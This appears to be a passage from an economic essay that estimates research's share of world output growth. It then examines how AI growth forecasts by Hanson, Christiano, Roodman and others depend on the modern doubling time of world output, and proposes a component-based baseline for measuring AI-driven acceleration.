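Organized research accounts for roughly 30% of a doubling of world output if it gets credit for the investment it brings about and for the methods that poorer countries adopt. The share is only about 13% if only its direct effect on productivity in rich countries counts. The 30% rises to a little over 40% if research also gets credit for everyone kept alive by lower mortality.

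### A ledger for one doubling

In the World Bank's series, world output grew by 3.35% a year between 1962 and 2023, measured in logarithms, so it doubled about every 20.7 years. The table divides that growth among its sources, using the market-rate figures from the preceding sections. The last column shows how much each source alone would have multiplied output over one doubling time.

| Source | Points a year | Share of growth | Output multiplied by |
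|---|---|---|---|
| Population growth | 1.56 | 47% | 1.38 |
| Growth in income per person at the frontier | 2.0 | 60% | 1.51 |
| Catch-up by follower economies | 0.4 | 12% | 1.09 |
| Composition effect | −0.6 | −18% | 0.88 |
| Total | 3.35 | 100% | 2.0 |

Capital deepening is not listed separately because it contributes to both frontier growth and catch-up. The last three sources are rounded averages over shorter periods, so they could easily be off by 0.1 or 0.2 points.

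If research contributes *c* points a year to a growth rate of *g*, the doubling time without it is

$$T = \frac{0.693}{g - c}$$

Removing 0.5 points from 3.35% lengthens the doubling time from about 21 years to 24, and removing 1.5 points lengthens it to about 37. Raising the amount removed from 1.5 points to 2.0 adds another fourteen years, so an error in a large estimate of research's contribution changes the doubling time much more than the same error in a small one.

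### Frontier productivity only

The narrow rule counts only the frontier productivity growth that economists can trace to research. In the United States, spillovers from private and public research add about 0.45 points a year to total factor productivity. Research also adds about 0.15 points to output per hour as a capital asset. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says a full account needs both effects, which total about 0.6 points. Rich countries produced about 70% of world output at market exchange rates in 2008–2017, and more before that. If they averaged three-quarters of world output and all gained as much from research as the United States, research added about 0.45 points a year to world growth.

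Counting private spillovers alone gives the lowest estimate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2018) put them at 0.21 points a year for 1987–2016, and at 0.14 for the last nine of those years. At the longer average, they would add 0.16 points to world growth, and the doubling time would be one year longer without them. At the high end, *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* calls a yearly return of 30% conservative. If the research does not depreciate, that return adds 0.8 points to growth at the frontier and 0.6 to world growth, which implies a doubling time of 25 years without research.

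The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) Intensity to Labor Productivity* puts the most recent contribution of research as an asset, for 2020 to 2024, at 0.26 points a year, which is higher than the long-run average. But four years are too few to establish a trend, and the difference would add only about 0.1 points to the world figure.

### Adding induced investment and the spread of methods

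Under the middle rule, research also gets credit for the machinery and buildings that firms add because productivity has risen. This raises research's contribution at the frontier from 0.6 points to about 0.8, and its contribution to world growth through rich countries from 0.45 to 0.6.

Follower economies that adopt the same methods with a constant delay also gain 0.8 points. If they produce a quarter of world output, as assumed here, they add 0.2 points. That figure is too high if followers adopt only some of the methods, but it leaves out all of their catch-up growth, part of which comes from adopting methods sooner.

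Some research, such as the crop breeding of the Green Revolution, also raised productivity in poorer countries without passing through the frontier. According to Gollin and colleagues, the new varieties spread easily because they were in the public domain and their seeds could reproduce themselves, so farmers sold or shared them with each other. They estimate that delaying the Green Revolution by ten years would have cost a cumulative $83 trillion by 2010, about a year of present world output.

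The 17% fall in the developing world's income per person from such a delay equals 0.4 points of lost growth a year since the mid-1960s, or 0.1 points for the world, which is the form the ledger needs. With no Green Revolution at all, the less likely case, the world would have lost about 0.4 points a year, so 0.2 is a reasonable figure between the two. Using 0.2, the middle rule gives a total of 1.0 point a year.

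### Adding population

The broad rule includes people who are alive because of research. Heuveline (1999) estimated in *The Global and Regional Impact of Mortality and Fertility Transitions, 1950–2000* that a quarter of the world's 6 billion people in 2000 were alive because death rates had fallen since mid-century. Those 1.5 billion people account for almost 0.6 percentage points of yearly population growth.

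If each of those people produced the world average, they added 0.6 points to output growth. But most of them lived in poorer countries. If all of them had, and each had produced the average for those countries, they would have added about 0.2 points. Their contribution would be lower still if, as Acemoglu and Johnson found, extra people crowd the existing land and machinery.

Crop research lowered births, which reduces the total. Based on the same figure between a delayed Green Revolution and none, the reduction is about 0.05 points if the people not born would have produced the average output of poorer countries, or 0.15 points if they would have produced the world average.

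| Contribution to world growth, points a year | Narrow | Middle | Broad, at poorer countries' output | Broad, at world average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-based productivity in rich countries | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Investment it induces there | – | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Frontier methods in follower economies | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Crop varieties for poorer countries | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
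| People alive because of lower mortality | – | – | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Fewer births because of better crops | – | – | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Total | 0.45 | 1.0 | 1.15 | 1.45 |
| Share of a doubling | 13% | 30% | 34% | 43% |
| Doubling time without research | 24 years | 29 years | 32 years | 36 years |

The broad columns attribute all of the fall in mortality to research, which is almost certainly too much. *Why has under-5 mortality decreased at such different rates in different countries?* reports that most analysts agree that science and technology underpinned the twentieth-century fall in death rates, but disagree about how much they contributed. *Global, regional, and national age-sex-specific mortality and life expectancy, 1950–2017* describes a rough split by the demographer Samuel Preston, who assigned a third of the gain in life expectancy to higher incomes, a third to education and a third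 to technology. The technology third was the gain over time that was not matched by a rise in income or schooling, so it may include the effects of other social changes.

If research is credited with only the third that Preston attributes to technology, medicine adds 0.05 to 0.2 points. Crop research's effect on births almost cancels this addition, so the broad rule gives about the same answer as the middle rule.

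Falling birth rates make the population part even more doubtful. Heuveline found that by 2000 the decline in fertility since mid-century had almost exactly offset the effect of lower mortality on world population, and he expected the effect of lower fertility to become much larger soon. If research also caused part of the decline in births, through contraceptives or higher incomes, the net effect of research on population could be zero or negative.

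These results depend more on how much research contributes to frontier growth than on the rules about population. The middle rule's 0.8 points are 40% of frontier growth. If research contributes a quarter of frontier growth, it explains 21% of a world doubling, and the doubling time without it would be 26 years. If it contributes half, it explains 36%, and the doubling time without it would be 32 years. Fernald and Jones's figure of four-fifths, which is partly a remainder, would raise the share of a world doubling that research explains to more than half and the doubling time without it to about 45 years.

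With purchasing-power weights, world output has grown by about 3.7% a year since 1950, and rich countries make up only a little over half of it. The narrow share therefore falls to about 9%. The middle share stays near 30% because follower economies' gains from research get more weight. At that share, removing research would lengthen the doubling time from 19 years to 27.

### Why the shares depend on the order of removal

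The sources of growth multiply one another, as the last column of the ledger shows. Under the middle rule, research alone would have multiplied output by 1.23 over 20.7 years and everything else alone by 1.63, so together they doubled it.

Adding research first raises output from 1 to 1.23, which is 23% of the total increase. Adding it last raises output from 1.63 to 2, or 37%. The 30% in the table comes from dividing growth rates in logarithms, a sensible convention that treats every source alike and gives shares that always add up to 100%. But 37% is the better figure for how much of the increase would have been lost without research.

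If each source's share is the part of the increase that would be lost without it, the shares add up to more than 100%. Removing research loses 37% of the increase and removing everything else loses 77%, for a total of 114%. The extra 14% is output that required both, such as the additional harvest when a larger workforce plants better seed, so it is counted twice.

Logarithms solve this problem only if the sources don't affect each other, but they do. Higher productivity leads to more investment, schooling produces researchers, and a larger population can support more of them. The third that Preston attributed to income also partly reflects research, because research raised incomes. Any rule needs a limit on how far to follow such effects, and reasonable people will choose different limits.

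The doubling times also show the effect of removing all research, a much larger change than governments or companies ever make. If the number of researchers has an exponent of one-half in Charles Jones's ideas equation, a cut in researchers would at first reduce the middle rule's 1.0 point as follows.

| Cut in the research workforce | Growth lost at first | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
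| 10% | 0.05 points | 21 years |
| 50% | 0.3 points | 23 years |
| 90% | 0.7 points | 26 years |
| 100% | 1.0 point | 29 years |

Halving research would remove less than a third of its contribution, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. In the model, growth would also recover after a partial cut, since ideas are easier to find when fewer have been found. Output would still be permanently lower.

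Jones and Summers argue that a small change may matter more than this suggests. Partners at one prominent venture capital firm could hardly predict at the start which of their investments would succeed, and the uses of basic research, such as general relativity's role in satellite navigation, are even harder to foresee. If nobody can tell good projects from bad ones in advance, a cut removes both alike, and the last dollar of research is worth nearly as much as the average one. This argument is strongest for basic research and weaker for product development, where firms can better predict the results.

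The calculation also differs from a real shutdown in timing. If every laboratory closed tomorrow, firms would still bring recent discoveries to market for years, and follower economies would keep adopting older ones for decades, so world output might take only slightly longer than usual to double the first time. The counterfactual doubling times describe a world in which research had not already been adding to knowledge.

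### Does scientific publishing set the pace?

Hanson's conjecture, based on the growth of journals, implies that science grew at the modern rate while it was still too small to affect the economy, and that world output later sped up to match it.

Newer data allow a better test than Price's counts of journals did. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz 2020) combined publication counts from four databases and fitted a single growth curve to the cumulative number of publications. That number grew by an average of 4.10% a year, doubling every 17.3 years. But a curve with several segments fits much better. The table compares the doubling time in each segment with that of world output, which comes from Hanson's sum of exponentials before 1952 and from the output data after that.

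| Period | Growth in publications, % a year | Doubling time of publications | Doubling time of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87 | 24.5 years | about 84 years (from 1750) |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62 | 12.6 years | about 49 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78 | 18.7 years | about 22 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08 | 14.0 years | 14.5 years to 1973, then 20 to 24 |

Between 1815 and 1881, publications grew about 37-fold, while world output grew about 2.5-fold. The output figure comes from Hanson's series, which includes De Long's allowance for new goods. Without that allowance, the series would show output taking nearly a century to double. Publishing did not determine how fast the nineteenth-century economy grew.

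Hanson expected the new mode to start small, so this gap alone doesn't refute the conjecture. But in a sum of exponentials, the new mode speeds up the economy by becoming most of it, and his fit puts that point in 1903. American research spending was still only a third of 1% of output in 1940. Science could have become that important only through its effects on the rest of the economy, and the conjecture doesn't explain why those effects would grow at the same rate as the number of papers.

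The period after 1881 fits worse, because growth in publications slowed by a third while growth in world output more than doubled on Hanson's curve. That curve is smooth and misses the effect of the wars and the Depression, so it probably exaggerates how fast output grew. Bornmann and colleagues point out that much wartime research was secret, so fewer papers did not always mean less research.

For about two decades after 1952, publications and world output both doubled roughly every fourteen years, as the conjecture predicts. Output growth then slowed, while publications kept growing as fast as before. If scientific publishing determined the growth rate of an economy that had already adapted to it, output should have kept doubling every fourteen years.

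The strength of this evidence depends on how one counts papers. Bornmann and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, based on one selective database, that publications grew 2.96% a year from 1980 to 2012. At that rate they double about every 24 years, close to the doubling time of world output in the same period. Both grew too slowly to double every fifteen years.

Early counts are less certain still. Only one of the four databases reaches back before 1800, and Bornmann and colleagues filled in the missing years of the others statistically. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) instead used references cited in later papers. They found three phases, with a growth rate that began below 1% a year and tripled from each phase to the next. In this series, early science appears to grow almost as slowly as the early economy, but the series probably understates early growth because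 it misses old papers that nobody cites any more.

Papers may also be a better measure of research effort than of research results. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study of more than 40,000 scientists, which found that papers per scientist had not risen overall in a century after adjusting for co-authorship. Most of the growth in publications therefore came from growth in the number of scientists. In Charles Jones's model, output per person grows only about a third as fast as the research workforce, so 5% annual growth in publications would correspond to about 1.7% growth in frontier income. There is therefore no reason to expect publications and income to have the same doubling time.

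This looser link fits the record better than Hanson's. A third of the growth rate of publications is about 1.8% a year for 1815–1881, 1.2% for 1881–1952 and 1.7% since 1952, and American output per person grew by 1.5%, 1.3% and 2.1% a year in roughly the same periods. But the factor of one-third comes from post-war data, and a rule that always predicts between 1% and 2% could hardly be far off. It also implies that the few scientists of the nineteenth century produced nearly all of that era's growth, when schooling, investment and practical mechanics surely contributed.

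Bornmann and colleagues reverse Hanson's direction of causation. They treat money mainly as something science needs, and note that countries grew rich for centuries without modern science. In Britain, they found that publications grew by 4.97% a year and the economy by 3.05%. But their economic figures include inflation, which is why growth for 1969–1987 comes out at 14.45% a year. Real output grew more slowly than 3.05%, so British science outgrew the economy by more than their comparison suggests.

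## How AI forecasts use the fifteen-year figure

Hanson studied growth modes partly to ask whether the world economy could speed up again, using the modern doubling time as his starting point. Other forecasters treat that doubling time as a recent point on a curve that has been steepening for thousands of years. Forecasters can also use doubling times to define an AI "takeoff", a period in which AI makes the economy grow many times faster than it does now. An error in the fifteen-year figure would change Hanson's forecast a great deal but would hardly affect these definitions of takeoff.

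### Hanson's extrapolation

Hanson assumed that the next change of growth mode would resemble earlier ones. In his preferred fit, the CES combination, the farming economy grew 246 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy grew 144 times as fast as the farming economy. For a third comparison, he used the size of the largest animal brains, which had doubled about every 34 million years since animals became common. The hunting economy grew about 150 times as fast as those brains did.

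If *k* is the speed-up at an earlier change, the next doubling time is

$$T_{\text{next}} = \frac{T_{\text{now}}}{k}$$

In that fit, industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, or 329 weeks. Dividing this by each of the three speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, which Hanson called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate." The precision is less impressive than it looks because the estimate rests on three ratios, one of which involves animal brains.

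His other fit, the sum of exponentials, has four earlier speed-ups, by factors of about 148, 267, 15 and 4. Dividing the current fifteen-year doubling time by these factors gives next doubling times of about five weeks, just under three weeks, one year and four years. The one-year and four-year results arise only because the fit includes a 58-year mode, which Hanson could not interpret. The 1998 message in which he first announced the idea and gave the fifteen-year figure had a similar range, from one month to four years, and he expected the change within about fifty years.

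The starting value affects the result twice. It is the number that Hanson divides, and it is also the end point of the last speed-up. If industry doubles output every 15 years instead of every 6.3, it is only 61 times as fast as farming, with its 909 years. For the farming-to-industry change, the formula therefore becomes

$$T_{\text{next}} = \frac{T_{\text{now}}^2}{T_{\text{farming}}}$$

The table applies both versions to three starting values: the limit in the CES fit, the usual fifteen years, and the 23 years world output takes to double at its 1973–2001 growth rate.

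| Current doubling time | Next one, if the speed-up is 246 (hunting to farming) | Next one, if the speed-up stays at 144 (farming to industry) | Next one, if the farming-to-industry speed-up is recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years | 1.3 weeks | 2.3 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| 15 years | 3.2 weeks | 5.4 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 23 years | 4.9 weeks | 8.3 weeks | 30 weeks |

In the last column, which is the consistent one, the forecast lengthens from about two weeks to seven months. In the sum of exponentials, a modern doubling time of 23 years raises the upper end of the range from four years to about nine. All of these would still be far faster than any past growth of the world economy, but the forecast of "weeks, not years" depends on the 6.3-year limit, which the economy has not approached.

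Hanson's dates for the change are much less certain than his growth rates. He estimated them by assuming that the industrial mode would multiply output about as much as an earlier mode had. In the sum of exponentials, this put the change in 1963, 2032 or 2066, and in the CES combination, in 1976 or 1996. Comparing industry with brain growth gave 2162 and 2072. Three of these seven dates had already passed when he published them, and slower growth delays the rest. If output had doubled every 23 years since 2000 instead of every 15, the economy would not reach the sizes he associated with 2032 and 2066 until about 2049 and 2101.

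He also worked through an example of how a change to a 2.3-week doubling time might look. The new mode raises the yearly growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million B.C. and 2040. An observer would have about six years between the first visible effect and a complete transformation.

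Hanson's forecast depended on past changes being a guide to future ones and on faster growth being physically possible. He admitted that it was hard to see in detail how an economy could grow so fast, but he pointed to computer hardware, which had doubled every one to two years for decades, as a suggestive precedent. He also became more cautious. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. A later version, which Holden Karnofsky quotes in *A note on historical economic growth* on his blog Cold Takes, says only that it "could see" one.

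His later popular writing is bolder. In *Flexible Law Wins*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that doubling times fell by a factor of more than 150 at each earlier change, within about a quarter of the old doubling time. Starting from fifteen years, he expects the economy to be doubling every few weeks or less within about five years, and he considers the change "already overdue." Hanson combines numbers from two fits here. A speed-up of around 150 at the industrial change requires the 6.3-year doubling time, while a fifteen-year doubling time implies a speed-up of about 60 and a next doubling time of about three months. Most of the post is about which countries would gain first, and Hanson suspects that places that can change their laws quickly would have the advantage.

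### Fitting an accelerating curve

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a simpler argument in *Hyperbolic growth* from a list of doublings in De Long's series without the allowance for new goods. After a doubling that took the first thousand years A.D., the next ones took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, and the one still under way had already lasted more than 20. The fifteen-year doubling, which ended in 1975, is the fastest on the list.

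Christiano accepted that growth had been slowing for forty years, but he measured history in doublings instead of calendar years. Measured that way, the slowdown covers only the last two doublings, and there was an earlier pause between 1860 and 1940, when two successive doublings each took forty years. He thought "the smart money is on acceleration eventually continuing." He illustrated this with a twenty-year doubling ending in 2025, followed by doublings of ten, five, two and one years, the last ending in 2043. He said he had little idea whether the acceleration would begin in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

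The first entry in that illustration was about right, since the latest doubling took roughly twenty years by the IMF's figures, ending around 2025. A ten-year doubling would be the first sign of acceleration. If the world economy grows by 3.1% in 2026, as the IMF forecasts, it would then have to grow by about 7.6% a year for nine years to complete such a doubling by 2035.

A reader's comment under the post uses the same method to argue the opposite. The commenter wrote that the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% to 3.5%. In earlier history, apart from rare fluctuations, three doublings had always brought faster growth, so the commenter concluded that growth may already have peaked. The 6% is above the average for the period, but growth did slow. Christiano replies to such doubts that extending forty years of slowing growth is also an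 extrapolation, from a shorter record.

Roodman put the idea of acceleration into a statistical model. In the version without randomness, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, *y*:

$$g = s\,y^{B}$$

If *B* is zero, growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant. If *B* is above zero, each doubling is faster than the last, and output reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55 from data since 10,000 B.C., with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling takes about a third less time than the one before. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth rates have risen roughly in proportion to the size of the economy. That corresponds to a *B* of 1, at which each doubling would take half as long as the one before.

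Roodman added random shocks, so that a plague or an early invention affects all later growth, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. In his plain-language account for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one simulated economy explodes by 3000 B.C. and others have not done so by A.D. 5000. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of sixteen years either way, and the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>. Roodman rightly does not take that probability literally. He interprets the model's infinite output as a sign that growth could become very fast or that the economy could collapse, and he showed that adding exhaustible natural resources to the model can turn an explosion into a crash.

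The slowdown fits the model badly, but the problem is more recent than the 1970s. In an accelerating economy of this kind, growth depends only on how many years remain before the date of infinity, $t_c$:

$$g = \frac{1}{B\,(t_c - t)}$$

With *B* at 0.55 and $t_c$ at 2047, and without the random shocks, the curve can be compared with measured growth at purchasing-power weights.

| Year | Growth on the curve | Measured growth |
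|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.1% | 4.8% (average for 1950–1973) |
| 1985 | 2.9% | 3.0% (average for 1973–2001) |
| 2010 | 4.9% | 3.2% (average for 2007–2025) |
| 2026 | 8.7% | 3.1% (IMF forecast) |

During the post-war boom the world economy grew faster than the curve, and the slowdown after 1973 brought the two growth rates together. They have diverged since about 2000 because the curve's rate keeps rising and the economy's has not. Roodman found the same pattern by fitting the model to earlier data and predicting the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least nine-tenths of the simulations, while all four observations since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. He concluded that the nineteenth century was probably a break with the past, and that it is hard to know whether the recent slowdown is permanent or "merely a century-scale pause."

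Others who fitted accelerating curves took the slowdown more seriously. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000), Johansen and Sornette estimated that their curve would reach infinity in 2052, give or take ten years, but they interpreted the slower growth since 1970 as the start of a new regime. The Slate Star Codex post *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* argues that the acceleration ended around 1960. That same year, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, evidently tongue in cheek, that it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but the population growth rate peaked within a decade.

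Roodman defends acceleration with a theoretical argument. Suppose that an economy doubles its labour, capital and skills and also doubles its technology, so that each unit of input produces twice as much. Output rises fourfold. The economy can then invest four times as much, so the next round of growth is faster. Standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume that technology improves at a fixed rate. The argument holds only if every input, including people, increases with output. Since the 1960s richer societies have had fewer children, which removes the link between output and population.

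### Defining a takeoff

Christiano also proposed calling an AI takeoff slow if world output doubles within a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of 19% a year, several times the present rate, so "slow" describes only how gradually growth speeds up. The definition does not depend on when the takeoff begins.

Suppose that output is growing by 3.3% a year, measured in logarithms, and the rate then triples every year, to 9.9%, 29.7% and 89.1%. A doubling needs 69.3%, so the economy more than doubles in the last of these years. Growth over the previous four years adds up to only 46%, which is less than a doubling, so the takeoff is fast. If the rate instead rises by half each year, output almost quadruples in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is slow. The takeoff is fast only if the growth rate multiplies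 by more than about 1.9 every year.

Christiano considered a hypothetical automated sector that doubles every one to two years. When it makes up a tenth of output, it adds at least five percentage points to world growth, and one or two years later it adds ten. Because this contribution grows only as fast as the sector does, he thought such a takeoff was unlikely to be fast by his definition.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the same organization as Roodman, chose a single threshold. In Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, he discusses whether AI could bring "explosive growth", meaning growth in world output of more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles in

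$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.3} \approx 2.6 \text{ years}$$

Growth of 30% a year would double the economy about six times as fast as a fifteen-year doubling time and nine times as fast as a 23-year one. The baseline affects how dramatic the 30% threshold sounds, but not whether the economy has crossed it. Davidson acknowledges that 30% is far outside the observed range, but argues that growth has increased a great deal over history for reasons economists do not fully understand, and that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another increase.

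Both definitions rely on measured world output, so errors in measuring it affect them too. An error of one or two percentage points a year would greatly change the fifteen-year figure but matters little when growth is 30% a year. The treatment of new goods could matter more, however, if AI produced many things that no one could buy before.

### Garfinkel's critique of the early data

Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, began the longest argument about these forecasts with *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). The paper tested the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim, based on population figures, that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began. Garfinkel found that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 B.C. appear to go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

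Even with these figures, Garfinkel found little sign of acceleration before the modern era. He fitted an equation like Roodman's to the population data, starting in 10,000 B.C. and adding one observation at a time. The exponent was not significantly above zero until about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, the exponent was above zero for most of the period, but mainly because of one observation, for 10,000 to 5000 B.C. Estimates based on radiocarbon dates of human remains and charcoal show sharp bursts of growth in many regions, often followed by a flat or falling population.

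Garfinkel also pointed out that fitting the equation can't distinguish steady acceleration from a single jump. If growth had been zero before 1700 and 2% afterwards, a regression on the whole period would still find an exponent above zero. A good fit to all of history therefore doesn't show that the Industrial Revolution continued an older trend. Garfinkel leans towards the view, held by most economic historians he had read, that it was a one-off change. China had perhaps thirty times Britain's population but made little technical progress in the eighteenth century, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which more people produce more ideas.

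Christiano and Roodman both replied in the discussion under the post. Christiano accepted that the data for A.D. 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. A 50% error in the population estimate for A.D. 1 would be enough to undo the apparent acceleration. But he thought that growth must have sped up at some point since farming began. If population grew fivefold between A.D. 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the previous ten thousand years, it would have grown 13,000-fold over those ten thousand years, which is far too much. This argument depends on the fivefold figure, since a doubling between A.D. 1 and 1500 would imply only about hundredfold growth in the earlier period, which he found much more plausible. He regarded Britain's lead over China as noise, because a difference of a few centuries is unremarkable in models like Roodman's.

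Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested for an exponent of one, when any exponent above zero leads to infinity. Garfinkel agreed that the criticism was fair. Roodman also argued that models with abrupt jumps can still produce extreme forecasts. In Hanson's model, a change to a doubling time of days could be followed by another change within days, and the sequence would also end in a singularity.

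The participants agreed more about the future than about the past. Garfinkel wrote that if growth has jumped twice, a simple estimate of the odds of at least one more jump should exceed 50%, depending on the assumptions. Christiano described his reading of the historical evidence as "maybe, maybe not", and conceded that decades of stagnation should raise the odds of more stagnation. Karnofsky thought that either account made a great acceleration this century plausible, but that the case was weaker if growth came in a series of separate modes, because there is no good reason to expect modes to follow a regular pattern.

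Two past changes are too few to estimate how large the next would be. In Hanson's sum of exponentials, counting one intermediate mode changes the longest forecast from weeks to years. Roodman adds that the model has no mechanism to explain a new mode. Taken literally, it implies that the industrial economy already existed two million years ago as a tiny component growing at its own fixed rate.

### Comparing the modern rate with the farming rate

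The growth rates that Hanson compares also have different sources. Before 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so growth in world output was mostly growth in population. Modern growth has come partly from population and partly from poorer countries catching up with richer ones, and neither can continue indefinitely. If a growth mode is supposed to be a steady rate that lasts, the rate for the industrial mode is the one the economy will settle at, rather than the one it reached while many countries were growing fastest.

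On the conventional view that Roodman set out to test, the world economy has a long-run doubling time of at least 28 years. If it settles at 28 years, the industrial economy grows only about 32 times as fast as the farming economy did. Hanson's method would then give a doubling time of about ten months for the next growth era, compared with 2.3 weeks in his preferred fit.

Hanson and Roodman both have a reason for comparing total output anyway. In a farming economy, better methods led to more people, while in a modern one they lead mostly to higher incomes, and only total output captures both. Farming growth also had a mixture of sources. Garfinkel lists the conversion of land to fields, the spread and improvement of crops and the accumulation of draft animals among the main ones, and the spread of crops resembles modern catch-up. The comparison therefore reasonably describes how fast the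 world economy has grown. It is a weaker basis for extrapolation, because the sources of farming growth lasted for thousands of years and two of the main sources of modern growth are likely to fade within this century.

Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, argued in the discussion under Garfinkel's post that an invention affects total output only in proportion to the size of the sector that uses it. A great improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have raised total output, because most of the economy was farming. Today, even large advances in agriculture and manufacturing make little difference because both have become smaller shares of output. Slow growth in the total can therefore hide fast progress in one sector, as it did in Hanson's account of early industry. An AI-driven acceleration could likewise be well under way in one part of the economy before the world's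 doubling time changed noticeably.

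## A sounder baseline for judging AI-driven acceleration

The effect of AI on growth is the gap between how fast the world economy grows and how fast it would have grown without AI. Nobody can observe the second rate, so forecasters have to estimate it. A fifteen-year doubling time is a poor estimate of that rate because it requires growth of 4.7% a year, and the world economy has grown about 3.2% a year since 2007.

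Suppose the world economy would grow 2.6% a year without AI, and AI raises that to 4.5%. The doubling time falls from 27 years to just under 16, and after ten years world output is 20% larger than it would have been. Someone who took fifteen years as the baseline would conclude that AI had not sped up growth. That baseline also understates larger accelerations. If AI doubled growth from 3.1% to 6.2%, the economy would be growing only 1.3 times as fast as the fifteen-year figure implies.

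### What current projections assume about AI

The main forecasters expect the world economy to grow by 3.0–3.4% in 2027. The IMF's October forecast is 3.4%, according to the Associated Press, and the OECD's is 3.0%, according to Reuters' *OECD expects AI boom to help offset Middle East energy shock* (2026). The Conference Board also forecasts 3.0% in its *Global Forecast Update*. The table also includes the IMF's April forecasts and an older long-run projection from an OECD working paper, *Long-Run GDP Growth Framework and Scenarios for the World Economy*.

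| Projection | Growth, % a year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2026, for 2027 | 3.4 | 21 years |
| IMF, April 2026, for 2027 | 3.2 | 22 years |
| OECD, September 2026, for 2027 | 3.0 | 23 years |
| Conference Board, for 2027 | 3.0 | 23 years |
| IMF, April 2026, for 2027, at market exchange rates | 2.6 | 27 years |
| OECD working paper, for 2005–2050 | 3.75 | 19 years |

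The forecasts for 2027 include spending on AI but few of the productivity gains AI might later bring. The OECD calls spending on data centres and semiconductors a key reason the world economy has held up this year. The IMF's October forecast assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate. In April, the IMF said strong productivity gains from faster AI adoption could push growth above its forecast.

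The building boom raises these forecasts and the war in the Middle East lowers them, so none is a clean estimate of growth without AI. Before the war, the IMF would have forecast 3.4% growth for 2026, but in April it forecast 3.1%.

The IMF estimates that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to global growth over the medium term, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. Added to growth of 3.2%, that would shorten the doubling time from 22 years to between 18 and 21. Even at the top of the IMF's range, the world economy would grow more slowly than the fifteen-year figure implies it already does.

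Long-run projections avoid the effects of a single war or investment boom, but they have other sources of error. The OECD working paper's projection of 3.75% annual growth was too high well before AI could have mattered. Growth has averaged only 3.2% since 2007, so the world economy would have to grow by about 4.1% a year from 2025 to 2050 to return to the projected path. According to the paper, its result depends heavily on its assumptions about population and total factor productivity.

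In *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, Liu and McKibbin survey more recent studies and find general agreement that growth in world output per person will keep slowing in the coming decades. The reasons include ageing populations, weaker investment, slower technological progress and levels of schooling that have stopped rising. The studies agree about rich countries but differ considerably about poorer ones. Liu and McKibbin's own projections to 2050 account for productivity growth, ageing and climate change. They also say that AI could counteract the productivity slowdown in advanced economies.

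### A baseline built from the components

A projection is easier to check if each component of growth has its own number. The table uses the estimates from the preceding sections, weighted by purchasing power and expressed in logarithms. In the high case, income per person at the frontier keeps growing by 1.7% a year and catch-up continues at its pace since 2000. In the low case, frontier income follows the additive trend in American productivity, and catch-up adds only about as much to growth as China alone does now.

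| Component, points a year | 2026, high | 2026, low | 2046, high | 2046, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population growth | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Frontier income per person | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Catch-up | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Composition effect | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| World output | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Doubling time | 22 years | 32 years | 25 years | 41 years |

Current forecasts are near or above the top of the 2026 range, so the high case is the better starting point for the next few years. The low case becomes more plausible later, as China approaches the frontier. The OECD already expects China's growth to slow from 4.5% in 2026 to 4.2% in 2027. Ageing could lower both cases, because the table leaves out changes in the share of people who work.

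The baseline's decline over time matters as much as its level. If the world economy were still growing by 3.1% a year in 2046, the same rate as twenty years earlier, growth would be 0.3 to 1.4 points above the baseline, and AI would be one of the main candidates to explain the difference. A constant baseline of any length would not show this difference.

### How AI could act on each component

If AI systems did the work of an extra 1% of the workforce each year, output would grow about two-thirds of a percentage point faster at first, and a full point faster once investment had caught up. World population growth has fallen by about 1.3 points since 1962–1973, so AI would have to add the equivalent of 1.3% of the workforce every year to offset that decline. Because statisticians count computers and software as capital, the gain would appear as capital deepening or total factor productivity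 rather than as labour.

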